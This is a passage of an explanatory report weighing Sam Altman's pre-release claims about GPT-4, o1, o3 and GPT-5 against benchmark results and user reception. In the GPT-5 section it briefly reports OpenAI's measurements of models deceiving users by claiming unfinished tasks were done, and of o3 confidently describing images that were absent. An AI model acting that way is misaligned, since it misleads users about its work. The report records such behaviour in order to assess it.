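# Sam Altman's claims about GPT models before release, and how the models were received

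## How a claim made before release can be checked

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT and the GPT series of language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue text that a user gives them). He talked about each of the company's main models before its release, in interviews, on stage and in short posts on X. His descriptions matter because he sees the models months before almost anyone outside the company. But he also sells them, and raises money from investors based on what they are expected to do. A listener can't tell from a remark alone whether it reflects what he has seen or his interest in selling the model, and can only check it by comparing it with the model after release.

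The models in question reached the public on these dates:

- GPT-4: March 2023
- GPT-4o: May 2024
- o1: September 2024 in a first version, with the full version on 5 December 2024
- o3: shown on 20 December 2024, released on 16 April 2025
- GPT-5: 7 August 2025
- GPT-6 Astra: 3 September 2026

Two of the entries need qualifying. Altman took part in the December 2024 presentation of o3's results, four months before customers could try it. The nonprofit ARC Prize reported in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) that the o3 OpenAI released was a different model from the one presented. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow "in the coming days". A remark from 3 September is therefore a launch-day statement, though most customers could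 not yet test it.

### What a new name was expected to mean

OpenAI has improved its models in two quite different ways, and a model's name doesn't show which one was used. Up to GPT-4, the main method was scaling, which meant keeping much the same design but making the model bigger and training it on more text with more computing power. Scaling improves every kind of answer, including casual ones, and OpenAI pays for most of it before release. People who had seen the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 naturally expected the name "GPT-5" to mean another improvement of that size.

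Reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, get much of their gain while answering a question. OpenAI trains them to work through a problem before they answer, checking each approach and dropping it if it fails. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) described o1 as having extra time to produce and refine this working before it commits to an answer. The working takes time and money on every question, so the model's ability depends on how much of both the user allows. ARC Prize tested an early version of o3 at two budgets chosen by OpenAI, 6 samples per puzzle and 1,024. By the estimates in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the larger budget used about 172 times the computing power and raised the cost of a puzzle from $26 to $4,560. It also raised the score. Both scores are valid for o3, but a claim that quotes only the higher one describes its performance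 at a budget hardly anyone could afford.

The gains are also uneven. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, argue that reasoning systems do reliably well where the training text covers the necessary knowledge and there is a way to tell whether an answer is right. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions, but writing a letter of condolence does not meet the second. Benchmarks also need right answers, so a reasoning model can score much higher on them while someone who uses ChatGPT for correspondence notices very little improvement.

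In February 2025, Altman announced that GPT-4.5 would be OpenAI's last model without the kind of reasoning used in the o series, and that GPT-5 would merge the GPT and o series, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI's much-anticipated GPT-5*. Part of the advance since GPT-4 had therefore already reached the public as o1 and o3 before GPT-5 was released. GPT-5 also added a router to ChatGPT that chose whether a fast model or a reasoning model answered each question, so two people who said they had tried GPT-5 might have been judging different models.

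### The yardsticks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Four benchmarks appear repeatedly in OpenAI's announcements and in the arguments that followed.

GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of a 448-question set. It has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), questions were selected if two experts had each answered them correctly and most skilled non-experts had got them wrong. On the full set, people who held or were working towards a doctorate in the field scored 65%. The non-experts scored 34%, with web access and over half an hour per question. The best models now score about 96% on Diamond in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, so the test does little to distinguish between them.

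SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model changes the code without seeing the tests, and passes only if every test succeeds. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026, explaining why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Its reviewers examined 138 problems that o3 could not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Every leading model OpenAI tested could also recite fixes or problem details from training for at least some tasks.

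FrontierMath is a collection of original math problems, and a typical one takes a research mathematician several hours. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, and a computer checks that answer. The research institute Epoch AI runs the benchmark, whose hardest section, Tier 4, has 43 problems. Epoch's page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that it corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, so scores from before and after that date come from different tests. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and has their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 for which it was to receive only the questions.

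The researcher François Chollet began ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids, infers the rule, and has two attempts at applying it to a new grid. The puzzles require no specialist knowledge, and ordinary people can solve them. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with harder rules. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with interactive environments in which the solver must also work out what the goal is. A score on one version is a poor guide to the score on the next. The released o3 solved about half of the first set and under 3% of the second.

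The fifth yardstick is a measure built on top of such tasks. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, publishes a "50% time horizon" for leading models, a method that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. (Where it has no usable times, it falls back on an expert's estimate.) Each AI model then attempts each task several times and either passes or fails. Through these results METR draws a falling S-shaped curve, which one can write as

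$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

In the formula, p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which p is one half. METR picks the h and β that best fit the model's passes and failures, and gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones.

Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours, meaning it should complete two-hour tasks half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and the model should complete 24-minute tasks 80% of the time and eight-hour tasks slightly under 25% of the time.

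The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long the model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person, when it finishes at all. The tasks are self-contained, can be scored by a program, and come almost entirely from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can take over any two hours of an employee's day. The people METR timed were also new to each task. In one experiment on METR's own code, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same issues. At that rate, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take someone who knows the project between 7 and 24 minutes. Succeeding "half the time" also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on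 each task. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded at about a third on every attempt, failed at another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR (2026) estimated that the true time horizon may often be half or double the published one, mainly because its suite has only about 230 tasks, and it calls anything above 16 hours unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon of about 4 minutes falls within that 2-to-30-minute range, so the measure overstates the gains made by its immediate successors.

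### Four kinds of claim

Altman's statements about upcoming models include scores, comparisons with an earlier model or with people, and hints. The evidence needed to disprove a statement depends on which kind it is.

A score is wrong if an outsider runs the same test on the same model with the same settings and gets a clearly different number. Developers' reported scores have mostly held up when checked this way. Epoch AI compared the GPQA Diamond scores reported by eight developers, including OpenAI, with its own runs and found no significant difference for any of them. But it checked only one model per developer on one benchmark, and with a standard error of two to three points it would have missed a small exaggeration. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that Epoch could not reproduce the FrontierMath score OpenAI gave for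 o3 in December 2024. That is weaker evidence against the score because o3 had changed in the meantime, but a score that is accurate for the demonstrated model can still mislead people about the product.

To refute a claim that a model is better than the previous one, a critic would have to show that the older model does as well on the same tasks, with the same tools and budget. The size of the improvement depends on which model counts as the previous one. GPT-5 looks like a far bigger step from GPT-4 than from o3, which had come out less than four months earlier. The test setup can also change between the two measurements. The news site TNW admitted, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, that its launch coverage of GPT-6 Astra had compared two scores from different harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). The improvement on equal terms was still enormous,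 but smaller than TNW had reported.

A claim that compares a model with people can be checked if it names the group and the kind of work, and if the model and the people are tested under the same conditions. It is false if members of that group do the work better. A model that scores above 65% on the full GPQA set has beaten specialists at multiple-choice questions in their own subjects, which is a real achievement but much less than doing a chemist's job. If a speaker says only that a model is like "an expert", critics will look for an easy task it gets wrong, defenders will point to a benchmark, and both can be right under their own reading of the claim. The widest such comparison is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. None of the five yardsticks measures that, and ARC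 Prize has said repeatedly that ARC-AGI, despite its name, is not an acid test for AGI.

A hint, such as a picture without a caption or a joke about what is coming, contains no explicit claim that a result could contradict. It therefore shouldn't count as a successful prediction when the model turns out well. One can still study the expectation it created.

### Performance and reception

Measured performance is how a model does on tests. Reception is how users, reviewers, experts and markets react in the days and weeks after release. Scoring them separately keeps good test results from obscuring a real complaint, or an angry early reaction from obscuring a real advance. Most claims should be checked against measured performance, but users are the proper judges of claims about what a model will be like to use.

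Test results depend on the choices of whoever runs the tests. A company chooses which benchmarks to include in its announcement, the computing budget, as the two prices for o3 show, and the harness. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI described how much a model's result could change without any change to the model. OpenAI argued that its settings were closer to real use, which may well be true, but a comparison is fair only if rival models are tested with the same settings.

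Other things also affect how a model is received, chiefly price and access. Altman's February 2025 plan gave free users a standard GPT-5 and kept higher levels of intelligence for subscribers. Chollet and colleagues cite Altman's figure that only about 7% of free ChatGPT users had ever used the "thinking" mode. So most free users were judging the quick answers, not the slower ones that the benchmark tables mostly covered. Personality also matters. Many people were angry when OpenAI removed GPT-4o at the GPT-5 launch, but their anger is better evidence of what they valued in GPT-4o than of GPT-5's ability.

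Expectations are the hardest influence on a model's reception to separate out, because Altman's own statements help to form them. People who expected a leap will be disappointed by the same model that pleases those who expected a modest update. A claim can therefore prove accurate on every test and still hurt the model's reception by raising expectations.

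## GPT-4, o1 and o3: claims and results, January 2023 to April 2025

### GPT-4

In January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out, Altman tried to lower expectations of it. ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous within weeks of its launch in November 2022, and a rumour was going round that the next model would have 100 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a language model has learned. Analytics India Magazine noted that GPT-3 had 175 billion, so the rumour implied a model about 570 times as large. Altman rejected the figure in an interview for the newsletter StrictlyVC. Tech Monitor reported his remark that people were "begging to be disappointed". He said they would be, because they expected something like AGI and OpenAI did not have it.

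OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In posts that day, preserved on Thread Reader, Altman called it the company's "most capable and aligned model yet" but also "still flawed, still limited", and warned that it seemed more impressive on first use than after more time with it. He also made claims that outsiders could check, saying that GPT-4 could pass a bar exam, that it could earn the top mark of 5 on several Advanced Placement exams (which American pupils take for university credit), and that it "hallucinates significantly less" than earlier models, meaning that it less often presents invented facts as true.

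OpenAI's technical report supported all three of his claims, though mostly with OpenAI's own tests. GPT-4 got 5s on AP exams in subjects such as biology, statistics and US history, and 2s on both AP English exams. On an internal test of factual accuracy, it scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. On the Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use to license lawyers, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 and GPT-3.5 scored 213. OpenAI estimated that this put GPT-4 at roughly the 90th percentile of human candidates and GPT-3.5 at roughly the 10th, and GPT-4's percentile became the best-known fact about the model.

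A percentile depends on who else sat the exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re‑evaluating GPT‑4’s bar exam performance*, traced the figure to approximate conversions from February sittings in Illinois. Many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and they score well below the general run of candidates, so the same mark earns a higher rank in February. He then compared GPT-4 with other groups:

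| Compared with | Overall percentile | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | not given |
| July candidates in Illinois | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates (estimate) | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed (estimate) | about 48th | about 15th |

Martínez reproduced the score on the multiple-choice half of the exam but doubted the essay marks, because the graders had not followed the examiners' official procedure. The researchers who first scored GPT-4's exam rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. His argument about the percentile is still stronger than theirs, because new lawyers are best compared with people who take the exam for the first time or pass it. But Altman had claimed only that GPT-4 passed. Its score of 298 is above the pass mark in every state that uses the exam, and it would still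 have passed unless the essay marks were badly inflated.

GPT-4 was well received at launch. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, demonstrated it summarising a blog post in a sentence in which every word began with G and turning a photographed sketch into a working website. Capelouto (2023) titled his article *OpenAI’s GPT-4 demo shows it can do some truly impressive things*. Within two weeks, a group of Microsoft researchers had described GPT-4 as an early, incomplete form of AGI (Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor), and an open letter had called on laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for six months. The letter suggests that its signatories also took GPT-4's abilities seriously.

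GPT-4 drew some complaints. Fortune (2023) stressed that the model still invented facts, and Analytics India Magazine observed that after nearly three years of speculation, only a perfect product could have satisfied everyone. *Sam Altman is over GPT-4* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman himself was disparaging the model a year later.

Altman was wrong that GPT-4 would disappoint people, except those who had expected AGI. He was probably right that it did not have 100 trillion parameters. OpenAI has never published the model's size, but nothing since has supported that figure. His forecast may also have helped prevent the disappointment he predicted, because anyone who had heard it expected less of GPT-4.

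### o1

By the summer of 2024, rumours about OpenAI's next advance centred on a project called Strawberry. On 7 August Altman posted a photograph of strawberries in planters, captioned "i love summer in the garden". When someone asked which prompt had produced the image, he replied that it was a real photo of his garden, according to BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-5 Upgrade May Be Close*. His followers took the post as confirmation of the rumours anyway, and VentureBeat reported speculation that Strawberry might be GPT-5.

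Strawberry was the internal name for o1, as Metz (2024) confirmed in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* when the model came out on 12 September 2024. The followers had guessed correctly that something was coming, but GPT-5, which some of them expected, didn't come out until 7 August 2025, exactly a year after the photograph. The photograph was only a hint, so it doesn't count for or against Altman.

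When o1 was released, Altman repeated his GPT-4 caveat on X almost word for word, saying that o1 was still flawed, still limited, and more impressive on first use than later. He then called it the beginning of a new paradigm, AI capable of general-purpose complex reasoning.

OpenAI made the bolder comparisons in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), announcing that o1 exceeded "human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA and placed among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the national mathematics olympiad. For its main charts, OpenAI had each model answer every question 64 times and scored the most common answer. By this method, o1 scored 78% on GPQA Diamond and GPT-4o scored 56%. Specialists with doctorates, recruited by OpenAI, scored just under 70%. On the AIME, o1 scored 83% and GPT-4o scored 13%.

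o1's AIME score varied a good deal with the number of attempts. With one attempt per problem, it averaged 74%. The score that placed it among the top 500 students was 93%, for which OpenAI generated 1,000 answers to each problem and used a separately trained scoring function to choose among them. The 93% is a fair demonstration of what more computing can achieve, but a generous basis for ranking o1 against students, who each submit one paper and choose their own answers.

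The model that customers got in September, o1-preview, was also weaker than the full o1 that made the headlines. It matched the full o1 on GPQA but scored 57% on the AIME with 64 attempts and about 45% with one. OpenAI published these figures and said it was releasing an early version. The full model followed in December and did as well on science questions as OpenAI had claimed. Epoch AI's *o3*, a page that compares several models, lists its score on GPQA Diamond as 77%.

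Below the headline, OpenAI's post also explained that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. People soon used "PhD-level" without mentioning that it referred to a multiple-choice test.

Scientists and technical reviewers were enthusiastic about o1. Andrew White, a chemist at the nonprofit FutureHouse, told *Nature* that observers had been disappointed by how little chatbots had improved at scientific tasks since GPT-4, and that o1 had changed this. Human Progress reprinted his comments, along with o1's score of 93% on the physics questions in GPQA Diamond. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* called o1 "head and shoulders above" every other language model and said it was surprisingly hard to write puzzles that o1 couldn't solve. The model correctly answered,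 for instance, that 100 pennies are worth more than three quarters and that filling a car with helium would not make it float away, questions of the kind that earlier models had got wrong.

People complained that o1-preview was slow, that it could not browse the web or read uploaded files, and that OpenAI at first limited subscribers to 30 messages a week. OpenAI also hid the model's reasoning and showed only a summary, partly, it said, to protect its competitive advantage. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* found the results outstanding, and its main reservation was the hidden reasoning. Developers minded this more than most, because they paid by the word for text they could not read. In OpenAI's own comparison, human judges strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

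Altman's claim of a new paradigm has held up best of the statements made that day. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since o1-preview appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

### The o3 preview

OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024, the last of twelve days of livestreamed announcements. Altman called it the start of the "next phase" of AI, according to the headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin* (2024). The evidence was a set of scores, two of which astonished people who followed the field.

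o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles with the smaller of two computing budgets and 87.5% with the larger. GPT-4o had scored 5%. François Chollet, who had long been sceptical of language models, wrote for ARC Prize that o3's result was "a genuine breakthrough". He did not think o3 was AGI, since it still failed some very easy tasks, and he predicted that it might score under 30% on the next version of the test.

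The report gave readers reasons for caution. OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it had helped. With the larger budget, the model produced 5.7 billion tokens (fragments of words) to solve 100 puzzles and took nearly 14 minutes on each. ARC Prize paid people about $5 to solve a puzzle. The estimate of $4,560 a puzzle for o3 was not yet available in December. ARC Prize could not give a cost for the larger budget because OpenAI had set no price, but it did publish the ratio of computing power between the two budgets, as an excerpt on Simon Willison's weblog shows.

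OpenAI also reported a striking score on FrontierMath. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's head of research, said on the livestream that every existing system scored under 2% and that o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to a transcript published by Business Ghana. Viewers who knew the term would have understood this qualification. OpenAI's chart also showed a lower score for o3 with less computing, but the 25% figure was repeated more widely.

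### Expectations and the FrontierMath dispute

Altman's posts in January 2025 made it hard to tell what was coming. Early in the month he published a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side." The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to follow. On 17 January he wrote that o3-mini, a smaller model due first, would be worse than o1 pro at most things but fast, and that o3 was "much smarter". Then Axios reported that OpenAI staff were telling friends they were "jazzed and spooked" by recent progress, and rumours spread that the company had secretly built AGI.

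On 20 January, Altman wrote that "Twitter hype is out of control again". He said OpenAI would not deploy AGI the next month and had not built it, and he told followers to "chill and cut your expectations 100x" (The Decoder, *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"*, 2025). Fortune (2025) suggested that his own post less than three weeks earlier had contributed to the hype.

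Altman's denial about AGI was clear, and nothing OpenAI released that spring contradicted it. His call to cut expectations a hundredfold cannot be tested, since nobody had said what the expectations were. It also did not correct the December scores, which were the most concrete reason to expect a great deal of o3.

Critics had meanwhile also questioned those scores because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, FrontierMath. Epoch AI had introduced it in November 2024 without mentioning the funding, which became public only with the o3 announcement, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounted. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems learned of the funding then or later. Critics worried that a company with both the questions and the answers could train a model on them or, more innocently, use them to decide which version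 of a model to keep, and that either would inflate the score.

Epoch AI accepted the criticism of its secrecy. It explained that its contract barred it from disclosing the funding without OpenAI's permission, which it received shortly before the o3 announcement. It conceded that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and should have done so. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. But a verbal agreement is weak protection, and the holdout set of 50 problems was unfinished when OpenAI announced o3's 25% score, so neither could establish whether o3 had been trained on the problems.

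In 2026 Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the main part of FrontierMath, where OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of 290 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 52% of those and 42% of the rest. On the hardest section, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had solutions to and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, which gives some reassurance about this model. But the main part had only 53 held-out problems, so the test could easily have missed a real advantage of ten points.

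### The o3 that customers got

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, calling them its smartest models to date and "a step change in ChatGPT's capabilities". That day Altman quoted on X the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who had used o3 before release and placed it "at or near genius level". OpenAI's own scores for o3 on the usual tests were slightly lower than those it had reported in December. Outside testers found much lower scores on the two tests whose December results had caused a stir.

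| Test | Preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 96.7% | 91.6% (OpenAI) |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.7% | 83.3% (OpenAI) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 69.1% (OpenAI) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% and 87.5%, by budget | 41% and 53%, by setting (ARC Prize) |
| FrontierMath | over 25% | about 10% (Epoch AI) |

Besides the change of model, ARC Prize listed several differences behind the fall in o3's score. The released version had less computing power, and OpenAI had not trained it directly on the puzzles. OpenAI had also added the ability to interpret images and tuned the model for conversation. ARC Prize could not separate the effects of these changes. It tried to run o3 at its highest setting, but the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize did not count the result because the easier puzzles tended to finish first.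 Epoch AI's *o3-pro* page lists a later score of 61%, still well below that of the preview on its smaller budget. On the second version of the puzzles, the released o3 scored under 3%, lower than Chollet had predicted.

The explanation for FrontierMath is similar, except that Epoch was also not involved in OpenAI's December test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing, and notes that the question sets differed, with 180 problems in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch's. Epoch's 10% agrees with the lower score on OpenAI's December chart, so extra computing is the most likely explanation for the higher score, and OpenAI is unlikely to have made it up. The result also counts slightly against the suspicion of cheating, because 10% would be strange if OpenAI had trained the released o3 on the solutions. TechRepublic's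 *OpenAI’s o3* sensibly advised readers to check version numbers, but customers had none to check in December, when OpenAI called the preview simply "o3".

In OpenAI's own tests, o3 and o4-mini gave false answers more often than o1. The system card, the document in which OpenAI reports a model's safety tests, includes PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. o3 answered 33% of them falsely and o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for o1. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct and more incorrect ones. o3 also answered 59% correctly, compared with o1's 47%, which supports this explanation. But the extra correct answers are of little help to a user who can't tell them from the false ones, and the error rate is hard to reconcile with the word "genius". Altman had promised fewer hallucinations for GPT-4, and many people assumed that each new model would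 lower the rate further.

Opinions of o3 depended on what people were judging. The Decoder's headline on the ARC Prize results was *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had been using the model, wrote on the day of its release that he thought it *was* AGI. *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent* (Kahn, 2025) described how o3 could search the web, run code and examine images while working out an answer. Much of the enthusiasm was for these abilities, which the December scores had not covered. External experts engaged by OpenAI found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult practical tasks. Epoch ranked it first of the 107 models then in its index, and METR's time horizon for it was about three times o1's.

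Altman was therefore right that o3 was much smarter than what OpenAI was selling in January, but the preview was misleading because for four months the public knew o3 by scores that no customer could get from it. The necessary caveats were available in December, but only outside testing showed how much they mattered.

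## GPT-5: the promises, the test results and the August 2025 backlash

### What Altman said before the launch

In March 2024, almost a year and a half before GPT-5's release, Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 "kind of sucks" compared with where OpenAI needed to get to. He also said, as Morris reported, that he expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. That was a high expectation, because people who had used GPT-4 already scoffed at GPT-3. Whether GPT-5 met it became part of a later dispute over whether AI progress was slowing.

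The long wait raised hopes further. When Reddit users asked in October 2024 why GPT-5 was taking so long, Altman blamed limited computing power and the complexity of the models (Field, 2025, *GPT-5 failed the hype test*). The Information later reported that OpenAI had developed the model Orion to be GPT-5, but released it as GPT-4.5 after it disappointed.

In interviews before the launch, Altman said that GPT-5 had made him "feel useless" and compared its creation to the Manhattan Project. Neither remark was testable, but both suggested something momentous. Two people who had tried the model early told reporters that its programming, mathematics and science impressed them, but that it improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

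On 6 August, the evening before the launch, Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*. The picture was only a hint, like the strawberries of 2024, but Hall, in *How to watch OpenAI’s ‘longer than usual’ GPT-5 reveal*, took it to mean that something big was coming. Field quoted an X user who wrote that after the post "everyone shifted expectations". Asianet Newsable noted that the picture had no text with it and found it an odd choice, since the Death Star belongs to the villains and the heroes blow it up.

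Altman also briefed journalists that day, and they published his remarks on 7 August as OpenAI released the model. He said GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student. The BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* quoted him as saying that GPT-5 was the first model that felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert". He promised fewer hallucinations and less deception. He also said he never wanted to go back to older models, and compared GPT-5 to the first iPhone with a Retina display, a screen so sharp that earlier ones looked blurred.

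His statements about AGI were more careful. *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* (Goldman, 2025) reported that he called GPT-5 a "significant step" towards it. Puck's *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) reported that he also called the model "very A.G.I.-like". Windows Central quoted a similar but weaker remark, that GPT-5 was "a significant fraction of the way to something very AGI-like". He told the journalists that GPT-5 was not AGI and was "still missing something quite important", perhaps many such things. One of them was the ability to keep learning from what it encountered in use.

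### How far "PhD-level" was true

Altman made a stronger claim on the launch livestream, describing GPT-5 as "a legitimate Ph.D.-level expert in anything", available on demand, Sherwood News reported. PhD-level ability was already a selling point in the industry. A month earlier, Elon Musk had called his company's chatbot Grok "better than PhD level in everything".

Carissa Véliz, a professor at the Institute for Ethics in AI, told the BBC that the launch might be "mostly marketing". She argued that AI systems had not yet been very profitable, so companies feared the bubble would burst if they let the hype drop. That motive is a reason to check Altman's claims, but it isn't evidence against them. Véliz added that the systems only mimic human reasoning. Test scores can't settle this, because a perfect mimic would get the same scores as a real reasoner.

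The scores can still show how well the phrase fits, depending on what "PhD-level" means. The GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 scores below come mainly from Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, and the time horizons come from METR (2026). The developers themselves reported the SWE-bench Verified scores and o3's GPQA Diamond score.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | A strong rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 83.3% | 86% | Grok 4: 87% |
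| SWE-bench Verified | 69.1% | 74.9% | Claude Opus 4.1: 74.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 3% | 10% | Grok 4: 16% |
| 50% time horizon | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 17 min | Grok 4: 1 h 49 min |

The phrase was true if it means answering exam questions at doctoral standard. GPT-5 scored well above the specialists OpenAI had recruited to take GPQA Diamond, though o1 had outscored them a year earlier.

GPT-5 did less well on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that GPT-5 pro, a version that reasons for longer, scored 42% with tools, just behind Grok 4 Heavy at about 44%. Epoch AI lists 25% for the standard GPT-5. These scores are impressive by human standards, since no single person knows enough to do well across so many fields, but an expert "in anything" should get most of the questions right.

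OpenAI also reported large gains in reliability, which people expect from an expert. *Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with web search switched on. Answers from GPT-5 with reasoning were about 80% less likely to contain a factual error than o3's, and answers without reasoning were about 45% less likely to contain one than GPT-4o's. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, o3 confidently described the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI also found deception, such as claiming to have finished a task when it had not, in 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses to real users, down from 4.8% for o3.

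OpenAI ran these tests itself, but they are specific and support Altman's promise of fewer hallucinations and less deception. They don't show that GPT-5 is reliable in every field. Users soon found that it kept answering that "blueberry" has three b's. It also labelled a map of the United States with invented states such as "New Jefst" and "Krizona". Language models process text in fragments of words, so counting letters is a known weakness and is weak evidence of how well a model handles chemistry. The mistakes show that the model's abilities were much more uneven than a human expert's. Its 10% score on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles ordinary people can solve, is further evidence of this unevenness.

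The phrase is least accurate if it means that GPT-5 could do a researcher's job. OpenAI had compared the model with professionals on an internal benchmark of complex work from more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics and engineering. With reasoning, GPT-5 did as well as the experts or better "in roughly half the cases", and the experts did better in the rest.

Programming results are similar. GPT-5 led Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified by 0.4 points, or about two tasks. OpenAI ran only the 477 of 500 tasks that it had validated on its own systems. Epoch AI lists a similar score for GPT-5, 74%.

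METR's time horizon for GPT-5 was nearly 50% longer than o3's, though the estimate was rough, with a confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes. In January 2026, after adding more long tasks to its suite, METR raised its estimates to 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5 and 2 hours 1 minute for o3. GPT-5 was clearly better than o3 on both sets of estimates, and a model that completes half of such tasks is useful to a programmer. But a researcher spends months on a problem and builds on what they learn from each attempt, and Altman himself had said that GPT-5 did not learn this way.

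### The launch and the backlash

The problems began during the livestream, when OpenAI showed charts that made GPT-5 look better than it was. The company apologised for an "unintentional chart crime". Altman explained that "people were working late and were very tired", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*.

Within a day of GPT-5's release, users were complaining that it still invented information and made mistakes in simple arithmetic and spelling, according to The Star's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 met with mixed reviews, confusion in first day*. Some of them had not been using GPT-5 at its best, because the router, which was supposed to send hard questions to the reasoning model, broke on the first day. Altman wrote on 8 August that the router had been out of action "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had therefore "seemed way dumber".

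Even a working router would have left a gap between the published scores and what many people saw. OpenAI had run its main tests at high reasoning effort, which it described in its announcement as the upper limit of what a ChatGPT user might experience. It also warned there that full reasoning might take a few days to reach free users, who would drop to a smaller model once they hit their usage limit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, argued that people underestimated GPT-5 because they judged the standard model instead of GPT-5 Thinking. This is a fair point about GPT-5's abilities, but OpenAI had told customers that they could type a question and leave the choice of model to ChatGPT.

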